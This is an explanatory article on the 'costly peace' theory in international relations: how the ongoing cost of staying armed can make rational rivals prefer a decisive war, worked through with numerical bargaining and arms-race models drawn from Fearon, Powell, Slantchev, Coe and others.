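# Costly peace: the price of staying armed as a cause of war among AI-equipped states and AI systems

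## Why is war between rational rivals a puzzle?

Costly peace is a political science explanation of why rational rivals may fight. Two rivals that deter each other must pay for soldiers, weapons and readiness every year. Over time, those payments can cost them more than one decisive war, which would end the rivalry so that the winner no longer needs to arm against the loser. The idea grew out of the bargaining model of war, which treats war as a failure to reach a deal both sides would have preferred to fighting.

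Wars destroy lives and wealth, yet states keep fighting them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, on which most later work builds, sorted the usual explanations into three groups. Leaders may be irrational and neglect the costs. They may order wars whose costs fall on soldiers and citizens. Or leaders who weigh every cost on behalf of their whole state may still end up fighting. He thought the second mechanism very important in practice, but set it and the first aside to see whether the third could explain war by itself. Slantchev (2005), in the lecture *Causes of War*, explains the reason for such a strict test. Perfectly rational actors are best placed to avoid a ruinous fight, so goodwill and mutual understanding will not remove a mechanism that traps even them.

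War between rational rivals is a puzzle because it is what economists call inefficient. Suppose a war ends with a border fifty miles further east. Had the two governments agreed on that border beforehand, each would have kept what it lost in the fighting, and both would have been better off. This holds for wars of any size, even those the victor is glad to have fought, as long as each side loses something by fighting. Anyone who wants to explain war between rational states therefore has to show what kept them from a settlement both preferred, not just that fighting looked attractive.

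### The bargaining range

A simple example shows how rivals can have a settlement that both prefer to war. Suppose two sides dispute a stake worth 1, such as a territory, and each wants as much of it as possible. If they fight, each wins everything with probability 0.5, and the war costs each side 0.1, in the same units as the stake. Each side can then expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.4 from war, so it will refuse any share below 0.4. If the first side gets more than 0.6, the second gets less than 0.4 and will refuse. Both sides therefore do better with any division that gives the first between 0.4 and 0.6 than with war. Political scientists call this set of divisions the bargaining range.

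In Fearon's notation, the first side wins with probability *p* and the two sides' costs of war are *c*A and *c*B. The range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B. Its width is *c*A + *c*B, the total that war would destroy (0.2 in the example), so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The costs are measured relative to the value of the prize, so two states that could gain little by conquering each other have high costs in this sense even if neither expects much damage.

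A bargaining range exists even when the odds are uneven. Slantchev works through a dispute over territory worth $10 billion, which one side would win with probability 65 per cent. War would cost that side $2 billion and its opponent $1 billion. The stronger side therefore expects to gain $4.5 billion from a war and the weaker side $2.5 billion. Yet the least they would accept without fighting adds up to only $7 billion, so a peaceful division would give them another $3 billion to share. War between them is therefore still a puzzle even though both expect to gain from it, which is a common explanation for why wars happen.

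Scholars of international relations call the absence of a world government anarchy. Anarchy explains why states are free to use force, but not why two states would choose a costly war over a deal that both prefer.

Fearon's result needs three assumptions, all of which he considers undemanding. He assumes that there is one true probability of victory, even if the sides estimate it differently, that states do not like to gamble when they could be defeated, and that the rivals can divide the stake as finely as they like. The last assumption looks the most doubtful, because some stakes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. Fearon answers that states can pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska, or tie the dispute to other issues. Where payment is impossible, the rivals could still draw lots, but Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that nothing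 binds the loser of the draw to accept the result.

### Two reasons a deal fails

One reason is private information, which is what a side knows about its own strength or resolve that its rival does not. In the earlier example with a stake of 1, suppose the first side makes a single demand, which the second can accept or fight over. If the first side knows that war would cost its rival 0.1, it demands 0.6 and gets it. If it instead sees a 70 per cent chance that the rival's cost is 0.3 and a 30 per cent chance that it is 0.1, a demand of 0.6 is still safe, but a demand of 0.8 is worth more. The larger demand succeeds against the high-cost rival and brings war with the other, so it is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. The first side therefore does better by accepting a 30 per cent risk of war. A low-cost rival cannot remove the risk by announcing its costs, because a high-cost rival would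 gain from the same announcement, so neither would be credible. Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914. Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia, but the German secretary of state had already written to his ambassador in London that there would be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Private information about strength is harder to solve than private information about costs. In the example, every type of rival would accept an even split, whatever its costs, but Baliga and Sjöström (2024) report in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature, that when the sides have private information about military strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace.

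The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it later. Slantchev imagines a territory that yields $10 billion in each of two decades. A war costs each side $1 billion, and the side that is stronger now would win with probability 75 per cent today but only 25 per cent in ten years. Fighting now is worth 0.75 × 20 − 1 = $14 billion to it. The most its rival can credibly offer for peace is the whole territory in the first decade, worth $10 billion, and $3.5 billion in the second, because by then the rival will be the stronger side and will settle for no less than 0.75 × 10 − 1 = $6.5 billion. Peace is worth at most $13.5 billion, so the declining side attacks. The rising side would promise a larger share of the second decade to avoid this, but both know that it would break the promise once it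 could. This is preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger, whatever the cost of arming. Thucydides explained Sparta's decision to fight Athens in this way. Powell traces two other kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power: surprise attacks when striking first brings an advantage, and fights over assets, such as strategic territory, that would make their holder stronger.

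Private information has dominated formal work on war, but Powell thinks it explains less than its popularity suggests. If rivals fight because they are unsure of each other, fighting should stop as they learn. Yet many civil wars continue after a few years, when both sides usually know each other's capabilities and resolve quite well. Britain moved towards war in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Powell admits that judgements about what Britain would have done with full knowledge are counterfactual, but they gave him a reason to study models without private information. Besides shifts in power, he found a second cause of war in these models, the cost of keeping the peace, which he calls "distinctly different".

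### Peace at a price

In the worked example, war costs each side 0.1. The calculation includes no cost of peace, because the two sides can only bargain or fight, and only fighting destroys anything. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, a doctoral dissertation at Harvard, identified this as the assumption on which the whole puzzle depends. He writes that in the basic models peace costs less than war "by construction", and that no empirical law supports the assumption. He grants that this simplification was useful because it poses the puzzle in the starkest terms. It also rules out in advance any war that the cost of peace might cause.

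Powell had noticed the same gap. He observed that economists who modelled conflict generally included the "guns versus butter" trade-off between spending on arms and spending on consumption but left out an explicit decision to attack, while political scientists typically did the reverse. The habit of omitting the trade-off has lasted. Baliga and Sjöström list this omission among the simplifying assumptions of their own survey, and only near the end do they discuss models that include the trade-off.

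Real rivals pay for peace, chiefly by arming. Arming is spending that improves a side's prospects in a fight and yields little else of value, since it uses steel and working hours to guard one side's share or threaten the other's instead of making things people can consume. The arming burden is what the rivals together spend on arming in each period of peace. An armed peace is a peace that holds only because each side pays to deter the other. A costly peace is any peace that destroys value, and an armed peace is the most familiar case. Coe describes others, such as when outside powers impose sanctions that only a change of regime would lift, or when people produce less because they expect a stronger neighbour to take the proceeds of their work.

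Suppose the two sides in the worked example must also spend 0.1 between them on arms that a war would make unnecessary. Peace then leaves 0.9 to divide instead of 1. Each side still demands at least 0.4, so the surplus that made a deal attractive falls from 0.2 to 0.1. If the rivals expect peace to use up more than war would, no surplus remains and no division satisfies both.

An obvious objection is that an enforceable agreement to disarm would leave the rivals better off than either arming or fighting, which leaves the question of why rational actors pay for arms at all. Coe concedes the point and gives the two familiar reasons. A state that disarms has no assurance that its rival will do the same, or that the rival's declared stockpile is the real one. Powell accordingly classes the mechanism as a type of commitment problem. Costly peace still adds to the theory, because a commitment problem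 by itself does not settle whether rivals will fight or arm. That depends on which costs less, so a historian who has found the commitment problem behind a war still has to explain why the two sides did not go on arming instead. Costly peace can also cause war without a preventive motive, since two rivals may be equally strong, expect to stay so indefinitely, and still find the arming burden too heavy.

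Coe concludes that a war that ends a costly peace can, in expectation, leave both sides better off than the peace they would otherwise have had. When peace costs nothing, war always leaves at least one side worse off than it could have been.

Several scholars had seen parts of this before him. Powell built models in 1993 and 1999 in which states choose how much to spend on defence. The economists Garfinkel and Syropoulos, who study what they call the puzzle of armed peace, cite the 1993 model for the idea that nations arm to deter a rival and preserve the status quo. In 2005 Slantchev was teaching "the cost of peace" as a fourth mechanism for war, alongside indivisible stakes, private information and commitment problems. In his version, the declining state can buy defences that keep its chance of winning a war a decade later at 50 per cent instead of 25. Peace is then worth $16 billion less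 the price of the defences, and war is worth $14 billion, so the state keeps the peace only if the defences cost less than $2 billion. He illustrates this with China's entry into the Korean War, arguing that Mao believed an American conquest up to the Yalu river would force the new Chinese state onto a permanent war footing, which it could not afford while it recovered from civil war.

Power still shifts in that version. In 2006 Powell dropped the shift and showed that the cost of deterrence could be enough to cause war. He also quoted a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or produce some form of dictatorship. Eisenhower did not start that war, so the letter is evidence only that a leader reasoned this way. According to Coe, the economists McBride and Skaperdas used the mechanism in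 2007 to explain conflict in low-income countries and tested it in a laboratory two years later. In Slantchev's 2010 model, the debt that a state takes on to arm itself can push it into war.

Coe judged that this work had not yet shown that the cost of peace had caused any actual war. He set out to show that it had, using the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as his example of a war caused by the cost of arming.

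AI actors are either states or firms whose power rests on artificial intelligence, or AI systems that pursue their own goals. The theory of costly peace was developed for governments and armies, so applying it to either kind of AI actor requires separate evidence.

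## When is fighting cheaper than staying armed?

Slantchev answered this question with a two-period model. The rivals are equally strong throughout and know everything about each other, so neither private information nor fear of a rival's rise can start a war. Whether they fight depends on the costs of arms and war.

### A rivalry of two periods

The two sides dispute a stake worth 1 in each period. At the start of each period, both decide at the same time whether to arm, and arms last for that period only. Each side then sees whether the other has armed, and they either agree on a division or fight. War costs each side 0.1, and the winner takes the stake in that period and any later periods. If both sides have armed, or neither has, each wins with probability 0.5. If only one has armed, it wins with probability 0.8.

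It is easiest to work backwards from the second period, when the rivals have no later period to consider. Suppose that arms cost 0.15 and that the two sides share equally whatever they save by not fighting. If neither arms, each gets 0.5. If only one arms, its expected payoff from war is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and its rival's is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. A deal saves the 0.2 that war would destroy, so they settle on 0.8 and 0.2, and the armed side keeps 0.65 after paying for its arms. If both arm, the odds are even again and each keeps 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35.

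| | Rival arms | Rival does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| **This side arms** | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| **This side does not arm** | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Whatever the rival does, this side is better off arming. The same is true of the rival, so both arm and each gets 0.35, although each would have had 0.50 if neither had armed. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, after a story of two prisoners who each gain by confessing, whatever the other does, but would both be better off if they both stayed silent. With these odds the dilemma holds at any price of arms below 0.3, because arming raises a side's share by 0.3 whether or not the rival is armed.

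Although both sides arm in the second period, they do not fight. By the time they bargain, they have already paid for their arms. War would destroy another 0.2 and save nothing, because no third period follows. The ordinary argument for a peaceful settlement therefore applies, and they split the stake. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, concluded that two trading countries in a similar rivalry also always gain by settling if they consider only the current period, however much they have spent on arms.

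In the first period the temptation to arm is even stronger, because a victory now brings the stake in both periods. Both sides again spend 0.15 on arms. This time war does save something, because neither side has to arm in the second period. If they keep the peace, each gets 0.5 twice and pays for arms twice, for a total of 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. If they fight at once, each has an even chance of a stake worth 2 over the two periods and pays for arms once and for one war, for an expected total of 1 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.75. Both prefer war. If arms cost only 0.05, peace gives each side 0.90 and war 0.85, so both prefer peace.

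Slantchev's general result is that no peace holds when the two arming costs together exceed the two war costs. Once both sides have armed in the first period, two periods of the stake are worth 2 to them together. War reduces this by their two war costs, and peace reduces it by their two arming costs in the second period. Each side refuses any deal that gives it less than it expects from war. In the example each expects 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.9, so their demands add up to 1.8, while peace leaves only 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 to share. A side payment cannot close this gap, because it moves value from one side to the other without adding any. Uneven odds do not change the total demanded. If one side would win with probability 0.8, it demands 1.5 and its rival demands 0.3, which is still 1.8. Coe notes that the result in his own model also depends on whether any surplus exists, not on who would get most of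 it.

Mutual disarmament would give each side 1, more than either war or an armed peace. The rivals cannot secure it with promises, because a side that secretly armed in the first period and attacked would expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 − 0.15 = 1.35. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, calls the general form of this limit a "war constraint". States can cooperate by keeping their arms low, but not so low that attacking becomes worthwhile.

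### A rivalry without end

In Slantchev's model, a war saves one period of arming. Few real rivals know when their rivalry will end, so a decisive war could save them many years of arming. The calculation below extends his comparison to a rivalry with no fixed end. It uses simple arithmetic and invented numbers, and comes from none of the works discussed here.

Suppose again that the stake is worth 1 per period to the two sides together, and that they expect to spend the same amount on arms in every period of peace. Five quantities then matter.

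- *K* is the arming burden in each period.
- *R* is what the winner of a decisive war must still spend in each period to guard what it has won.
- *C* is what the war costs the two sides together, once.
- *d* is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next period counts relative to this one.
- *q* is the probability that the war is decisive. If it is not, the rivals go back to arming as before.

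Suppose that both sides have already armed for the current period. A decisive war now saves *K* − *R* in the next period and in every period after that. From today's point of view the next period's saving is worth *d* times its size, the one after that *d*² times, and so on. The series *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … adds up to *d* / (1 − *d*). Since the saving arrives only with probability *q*, war is jointly cheaper than peace when

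*q* × *d* × (*K* − *R*) / (1 − *d*) > *C*.

Slantchev's result is the special case in which one further period remains, that period is not discounted, victory is certain to be decisive, and the winner has nothing left to guard against. The left side then reduces to *K*.

Suppose *d* = 0.95, so the whole future counts for as much as 19 years like the present one. Suppose also that the arming burden is 3 per cent of the stake each year, the war cost is 40 per cent of one year's stake, and war would certainly be decisive, with no need for the winner to guard its gains. The expected saving from war is then 19 × 0.03 = 0.57 of a year's stake. This is more than the war cost of 0.4, so fighting wastes less than staying armed. If the winner had to spend 1.5 per cent of the stake each year on guarding its gains, the saving would fall to 0.285, and peace would waste less.

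Changing the other quantities can reverse the result just as easily. Each row below changes one number in the example and keeps the war cost at 0.4.

| Change to the example | Expected saving | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | War |
| The winner spends 0.015 a period on guarding | 0.285 | Peace |
| The war is decisive with probability 0.6 | 0.34 | Peace |
| The discount factor is 0.90 | 0.27 | Peace |
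| The arming burden is 0.02 | 0.38 | Peace |
| The rivalry has a 5 per cent chance of ending by itself each period | 0.28 | Peace |

War stops being cheaper in this example once guarding costs more than about 0.009 a period, or once the chance of a decisive result falls below about 70 per cent. Garfinkel and Syropoulos put global military spending at a little over 2 per cent of world output. As a rough comparison, two rivals that spent 2 per cent of their output on deterring each other would be near the dividing line in this example, and would narrowly prefer peace.

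Most military budgets cover more than one enemy, though, and only the part that a war would make unnecessary belongs in *K*. A state with three rivals that defeats one of them still has to arm against the other two. Coe counts any costs of peace that continue after a war as part of the cost of fighting, along with the direct destruction. The need for a large occupying garrison can therefore remove the reason for the war.

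The chance that a war is decisive matters for a similar reason. In Coe's model of the Iraq War, a war can end only in complete victory for one side. He argues that allowing other outcomes would not change his conclusion, as long as the United States still had a substantial chance of a complete victory that it could expect to end the costs of containing Iraq. A leader who expects a ceasefire followed by rearmament can't expect that saving.

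The last row of the table covers the chance that the rivalry ends without a war. A war saves only the spending on arms that would otherwise have continued. If each year brings a 5 per cent chance that the rival's government falls or the dispute loses its importance, savings in distant years count for much less, because the rivals might not have needed arms by then. Two governments with identical budgets could reach opposite conclusions about war because one expects the rivalry to fade. The same budget is a stronger reason for war when the rival's behaviour suggests that it will never change.

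### Why patience can make war more likely

A higher discount factor makes war more attractive, which surprises people who know game theory from other settings. In the example, raising *d* from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the expected saving from 0.57 to 2.97. Patient rivals would therefore fight to escape an arms burden that less patient rivals would tolerate. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find the same pattern in their model, where peace is more likely to be stable when war is very destructive and when countries discount the future heavily.

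This seems to contradict the folk theorems of game theory, which show that players who meet repeatedly and care enough about later meetings can usually sustain cooperation, because anyone who cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. That argument assumes that the victim will still be able to punish, which is not true after a decisive war. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, describe the reward for winning as compounding. If doing better than an opponent today means doing better tomorrow as well, a side that settles gives up the chance of a permanent advantage, and that chance is worth more to a side that looks further ahead.

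A disarmed peace has the same weakness. With *d* = 0.95, a stake of 1 in every period, including the current one, is worth 20 today. Two disarmed rivals that split it get 10 each. If one arms alone and attacks, it wins everything with probability 0.8, so the attack is worth 16 before subtracting the comparatively small costs of arms and war. Greater patience raises the value of disarmament and of the attack in the same proportion, so it doesn't protect the agreement. Lasting destruction protects it by making the attack worth less. If the war permanently ruined 40 per cent of the stake, the attack would be worth at most 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, and neither side would gain by attacking.

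In *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, McBride and Skaperdas (2005) model an endless rivalry in which the adversaries cannot enforce long-term contracts about arms, and open conflict changes their future positions in a way that peace does not. They identify conditions under which the adversaries cannot keep even short-term agreements, although the fighting that follows leaves society poorer. Both assumptions are needed, because the rivals would stop arming if they could enforce a contract, and fighting would not reduce their future spending on arms if it left them in the same position as peace.

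### Lasting damage and the advantage of attacking

The calculation above is weak because it counts the damage from war only once. If *d* is close enough to 1, any permanent saving outweighs any one-time loss, so very patient rivals would fight even a terrible war to avoid a trivial burden. Powell avoids this conclusion by making the damage permanent. In his model, each state divides its own resources between consumption and defence in every period. An attacker that wins takes over the loser's resources and can devote everything to consumption, but the war permanently destroys a fixed share of those resources.

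Very patient states then compare two lasting losses. Even when attacking brings no special advantage, at least one state prefers war if the war destroys a smaller share of resources than the two states together spend on deterrence. If deterrence takes 3 per cent of their combined resources, a war that permanently destroyed 2 per cent would be worth fighting to escape that burden, but one that destroyed 5 per cent would not be, however patient the states were.

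Powell's condition contains one more term, the cost of standing on the defensive. A state that has decided to attack can choose its forces for that purpose, while its rival has only the forces it chose for deterrence. Suppose that this raises the first state's chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.52, and that the same preparation by its rival would lower the first state's chance to 0.48. The difference is 0.04. If war destroys 5 per cent of the resources, this advantage is worth 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038. Adding the 3 per cent burden of arms gives 0.068, which exceeds 0.05, so at least one state prefers to attack, even though the war destroys more than the arms cost. The figures are illustrative, but a small advantage for an attacker can matter as much as the whole defence budget.

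War can therefore break out even when the two countries together would lose more from it than from an armed peace. Garfinkel and Syropoulos argue that a stable peace requires both countries to do better under it than under war, and neither to gain by attacking while the other expects a settlement. In their model, peace can meet the first requirement but fail the second when the countries are similar in size, because they arm most heavily against each other and so each would save the most on arms by eliminating its rival. When resources are more unevenly divided, an armed peace can last because the smaller country has little to fight with and the larger one would save less on arms.

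Trade changes these results because Garfinkel and Syropoulos assume that war ends it. When the two countries' goods are different enough, the gains from trade alone can keep the peace, even if fighting destroys nothing. When the goods are similar, the countries gain little from trade, and moderately destructive war remains attractive if they are evenly matched. If war is destructive enough, peace is stable however little the countries gain from trade, although they may still arm. The model is theoretical, comes from a working paper, and simplifies the gains from trade. Its results still show that *C* should include whatever the rivals lose by no longer dealing with each other, as well as the physical damage.

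### Can a war leave both sides better off?

In Slantchev's example, each side expects 0.75 from war and 0.70 from peace, so both expect to gain by fighting. Coe explains why this cannot happen when peace costs nothing by asking who regrets the war at the moment it starts. If a declining state attacks, the rising state regrets the war because it would have gained from waiting. If private information causes the war, the side that discovers its opponent is stronger than it thought regrets it. These wars transfer value from one side to the other and destroy some of it, whereas a war that ends a costly peace can increase the total.

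War can leave the two sides with more in total than peace and still make one of them worse off. After the rivals in Slantchev's example have armed in the first period, peace leaves 1.7 for them to share, and each expects 0.9 from war. If they divided the 1.7 equally, both would gain 0.05 by fighting. If the existing arrangement gave one side 0.95 and the other 0.75, the first would lose 0.05 by fighting and the second would gain 0.15, so the second would attack.

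Coe questions the usual advice for preventing wars, which is for outsiders to make fighting more expensive through sanctions, pressure for a ceasefire or peacekeeping troops. If peace is free, this helps the rivals as long as the pressure is strong enough to work. Slantchev's declining side, which disputed a territory worth $10 billion in each of two decades, attacked when war cost each side $1 billion. If outsiders raised that to $1.5 billion, war would be worth $13.5 billion to the declining side, and its rival could credibly offer it up to $14 billion. The rivals would keep the peace and share the full $20 billion, instead of the $18 billion left after the original war.

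The same pressure does harm when the cost of arms is the cause of war. In the earlier example, the rivals pay 0.15 for arms and 0.1 for war, and each expects 0.75 from fighting. If outsiders raise the war cost to 0.12, the rivals still fight and each expects 0.73. If outsiders raise it to 0.16, war is worth only 0.69, so the rivals choose peace and get 0.70 each. The intervention has prevented a war but left both sides worse off than the original war would have. To leave them better off, it would also have to bring the price of arms below 0.125, so that two periods of armed peace would be worth more than 0.75. Coe therefore thinks policy-makers would gain a great deal from being able to tell whether a war was mainly due to the cost of peace.

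Coe's conclusion depends on how the model counts gains and losses. The 0.75 for war is an average of 1.75 for the winner and −0.25 for the loser, while peace gives each side a certain 0.70. A government that would give up more than 0.05 to avoid that gamble prefers peace, even though war has the higher average. Coe allows for this in principle by counting uncertainty as a cost of war for actors who dislike risk. For most governments facing possible destruction, that cost would have to be large.

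The calculation also treats each side as a single actor and counts all its losses in the cost of war. But leaders who can leave the costs of war to others can find war cheaper than arming even when their citizens would not. The calculation leaves out neighbouring countries that receive refugees or lose trade. Coe writes that such a war may "possibly" be in the world's interest, but leaves the question for later work. The argument shows only that preventing a war between two armed rivals does not necessarily leave them better off.

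### Is this only a commitment problem?

A sceptic can accept every calculation so far and still deny that costly peace is a separate cause of war, since the rivals would neither arm nor fight if they could trust each other to stay disarmed. Coe agrees that this commitment problem is the origin of the waste, but replies that war is only one form of it. Rivals may also arm, impose sanctions or support opposing sides in someone else's war, and he regards these as partial substitutes. The commitment problem explains why the rivals waste something, and the relative cost of the options explains why they fight.

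In Slantchev's example, the rivals face the same Prisoner's Dilemma whether arms cost 0.15 or 0.05, and neither can commit to staying disarmed. They fight at 0.15 but not at 0.05. The commitment problem is present in both cases, so it cannot explain why they fight in only one.

Coe thinks that models without a cost of peace contain this error, and so predict war too often. Powell makes a related argument for being more specific. If different wars have in common only that states could not bind themselves, "commitment problem" becomes a catch-all label that explains very little. He wanted a small number of mechanisms that each apply to many cases.

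Costly peace differs from preventive war because its motive depends on the cost of arms. If arms were free, a declining side would still attack before it weakened further, but rivals of equal strength would have no military spending to escape by fighting.

The sceptic is right that the cost of arming can be hard to separate from the fear of decline. Armed rivals stay equal because both keep paying for arms, and if one stopped, power would shift against it. A historian who reads that a government attacked because it could not keep up may not be able to tell whether it feared the cost of arming or the decline that would follow if it stopped. In some cases, war would not have happened without both. Coe notes that even when the cost of peace is too small to cause war by itself, it can make another cause of war worse.

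Slantchev's declining side kept the peace because its rival could offer it $14 billion for peace, and it expected only $13.5 billion from a war that would cost each side $1.5 billion. Suppose now that it must spend $1 billion on arms in the second decade to keep its 25 per cent chance of winning then. Peace is now worth at most $13 billion to it, less than the $13.5 billion it expects from war, so it attacks. The cost of arms alone would not have led to war, because two equally strong rivals would not fight a war costing them $3 billion together to save $1 billion. Nor would the shift in power alone, since the declining side had accepted it when arms were free.

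## What decides how much deterrence costs?

In Slantchev's two-period model, each side either buys arms at a fixed price or goes without. Real governments choose how much to spend, and the amount that deters a rival depends on the rival's own spending and on what it would gain by winning. Several political scientists have therefore built models in which the states' own choices determine the burden of arming. They disagree about the effects of patience and of more decisive wars, but most find that the burden can grow until the states would rather fight.

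### The least that deters

Powell (1993), in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, modelled two states that take turns dividing their resources between arms and the things they value for their own sake, and that repeatedly decide whether to attack. Powell derived conditions that guarantee that a peaceful equilibrium exists, meaning a pair of policies under which neither state attacks and neither would gain by changing its policy alone. If there are several such equilibria, the same one is best for both states.

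*Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) describes two limits on the spending that can keep the peace in Powell's model. If the states spend too little, one of them can arm heavily, attack and expect to gain. If they spend too much, they have so little left to consume that they would rather fight, even with only an equal chance of winning. Within these limits, both states do best with the least arms. Peace fails when deterring an attack takes more spending than the states are willing to bear.

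A numerical example shows both limits. Each state receives 1 in every period and cares so much about the future that it hardly notices the cost of a single period. A state that wins a war has 1.5 in every later period, because it takes over part of the loser's resources, and the loser has nothing. For the odds, the example uses a formula that Fearon suggested in 2018:

attacker's chance of winning = *m* × attacker's arms / (*m* × attacker's arms + defender's arms).

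The number *m* measures how effective attack is relative to defence. If *m* is 0.25, an attacker needs four times the defender's arms for an even chance of winning. A state that plans to attack spends its whole income of 1 on arms for one period. If its rival spends 0.25 on arms, the attack succeeds with probability 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5 and is worth 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 a period. Peace is also worth 0.75 to a state that spends 0.25 on arms, so the rival's spending is just enough to deter an attack. If each state spent 0.1, peace would be worth 0.9 and an attack 1.07. If each spent 0.6, peace would be worth only 0.4 and an attack 0.44. In this example, peace holds only if both states spend between 0.25 and 0.5.

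A quarter of income is a heavy burden, but its size depends on the value of conquest. If the winner had 1.1 a period instead of 1.5, each state would need to spend only about 0.035 on arms. If victory left the winner no richer than an unarmed peace, neither state would need to arm.

### Why the burden feeds on itself

Half of the 0.25 that each state spends on arms in the example is needed only because that spending makes peace worth less. A state that spent nothing on arms would get 1 from peace, and its rival could deter it by spending 0.125. But the state must also spend 0.125 to deter its rival. Peace is then worth only 0.875 to it, and the rival has to spend 0.179 to deter it. When both spend 0.179, peace is worth 0.821 to each, and each needs to spend 0.207. The increases become smaller, and each state's spending approaches 0.25.

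Fearon built his 2018 model around this feedback loop. He writes that arming to deter "lowers a state's value for living with the status quo". Arming creates an externality, meaning a cost that one party's choice imposes on another. When a state arms for its own protection, it forces its rival to arm as well. Peace is then worth less to the rival, which has more reason to attack.

The loop does not always settle. If attackers needed only three times the defender's arms for an even chance, the same steps would run 0.167, 0.267, 0.348, 0.434, 0.550 and 0.778, and the next would exceed the state's whole income. No amount of arms would then keep the peace. The spending required rises steeply as that ratio falls, from 0.06 of each state's income if attackers need ten times the defender's arms to 0.16 at five times, 0.25 at four times and 0.33 at 3.75 times. At 3.7 times, no level of spending keeps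 the peace. The thresholds are this high because attackers here can spend their whole income before the defender responds, which few real states could do. Even so, a modest change in military technology can end a peace that looked affordable.

Most writers on the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make another less safe, attribute it to uncertainty. Two states that both want to keep what they have may still clash because neither can be sure of the other's aims. Fearon's loop can arise without that uncertainty, so the states cannot escape it by learning more about each other.

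States may also spend more on arms than deterrence requires. In Fearon's 2018 model, arms influence how states settle other disputes, so each can gain by having more than its rival. They can avoid this extra spending by agreeing to arm less, as long as neither would then prefer to attack.

### Weapons that last

The states in Powell's model buy their arms anew each time, which Fearon compares to deciding each year how many soldiers to employ. Tanks and missiles last longer. In Fearon's 2011 draft, each state chooses in every period whether to build one more unit of arms, sees what the other has built, and then decides whether to attack. Units never wear out and cost nothing to keep.

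In the simplest version, an attack succeeds only if the attacker has some fixed multiple of the defender's arms. The states build until neither could attack successfully by adding one more unit before the other responds. They stop at one unit each if an attacker needs three times the defender's arms, at two if it needs twice as many, and at three if it needs one and a half times as many. The stopping point rises without limit as the multiple approaches one. Poor monitoring also prolongs the race, because a state can build more before its rival notices.

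In the fuller version, victory is a matter of probability. Two evenly matched states then either build up to the first stable level and stop, or fight at the outset because the build-up would cost more than it is worth. Suppose that each unit of arms costs *u*, the discount factor is *d*, the first stable level is *n* units each, and a war destroys *L* in every later period. Both states buy a first unit whether they plan to race or to fight, so only the other *n* − 1 units count against peace. Fearon's condition for fighting at the outset then becomes

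*u* × (1 − *d*^(*n* − 1)) > *L* / 2.

The left side is the average cost per period of the remaining units, and the right side is each state's half of the damage.

In Fearon's example, a unit costs half of one period's income, the discount factor is 0.9 and the winner of a war receives 1.8 a period, so war destroys 0.2 of the 2 that the states would otherwise have together. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of all arms, the stable level is three units each. The left side is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.095 and the right side is 0.1, so the states narrowly prefer to build. If the odds depend on the squares of the two arsenals, a small lead raises the chance of winning by more, and the stable level rises to six. The left side becomes 0.5 × (1 − 0.9⁵) = 0.205, so the states fight rather than start an arms race. Fearon finds that if they had already owned four or five units each, they would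 have built up to six, because they would already have paid for most of the arms.

Fearon concludes that expecting an expensive arms race can be dangerous because it makes fighting now more attractive. It would also make states run greater risks in crises over other matters, and he says realist writers on international politics have almost completely missed this pressure. For evenly matched states, he does not consider the race itself dangerous, since a state that failed to keep up would be in more danger.

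Real weapons need crews, fuel and repairs. Fearon did not fully analyse these costs, but he gave a condition that any stable level must meet once states pay for upkeep. In the version of his example with three units each, an upkeep cost of 1 per cent of income per unit in each period raises the lowest possible stable level to four units. But four units fail the test for racing even without counting upkeep, because 0.5 × (1 − 0.9³) = 0.136 is more than 0.1, so the states would fight. At 2 per cent, no level is stable. Upkeep makes a decisive war attractive because states must keep paying for their arms instead of paying once.

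The burden also falls unevenly when only one state wants to expand. That state has no attack to deter, and it gains nothing from a large army if its rival is sure to match it. The state that wants to keep things as they are usually has at least as many arms. War can still break out if the expansionist state builds up its arms while its rival risks not matching them to save money, but in the five cases Fearon calculated this happens only about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the time. This kind of war differs from one fought to avoid a costly race, because both states would prefer a transfer of territory or money to fighting, if they could rely on it.

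### When attack gains on defence

The models so far suggest that an advantage for attackers is bad for everyone, since it makes deterrence more expensive and can end the peace. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe extended Fearon's 2018 model to study how states fare after peace has failed. They measured the two states' welfare as the present value of all they can expect to receive, and found that it first falls and then rises as attack gains on defence.

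The falling side of the U follows from the feedback loop. When defence is very strong, a few arms deter an attack, and the states keep almost everything they produce. As attack becomes easier, each state has to spend more to deter the other. At some point no level of spending is enough, and the states go to war. If defence still has some advantage at that point, welfare keeps falling until attack and defence are equally strong.

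Welfare then rises for two reasons. First, extra arms improve a state's chance of winning most when attack and defence are balanced. Under the formula above, a state attacking an equally armed rival can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 52.4 per cent by adding 10 per cent to its arms if *m* is 1, but only from 90 to 90.8 per cent if *m* is 9. Striking first then matters much more than having the larger army, so both states put less into the war. Second, Bressler and colleagues model war as a series of operations, each of which is more likely to end the war when attack is strong, so wars are shorter and destroy less.

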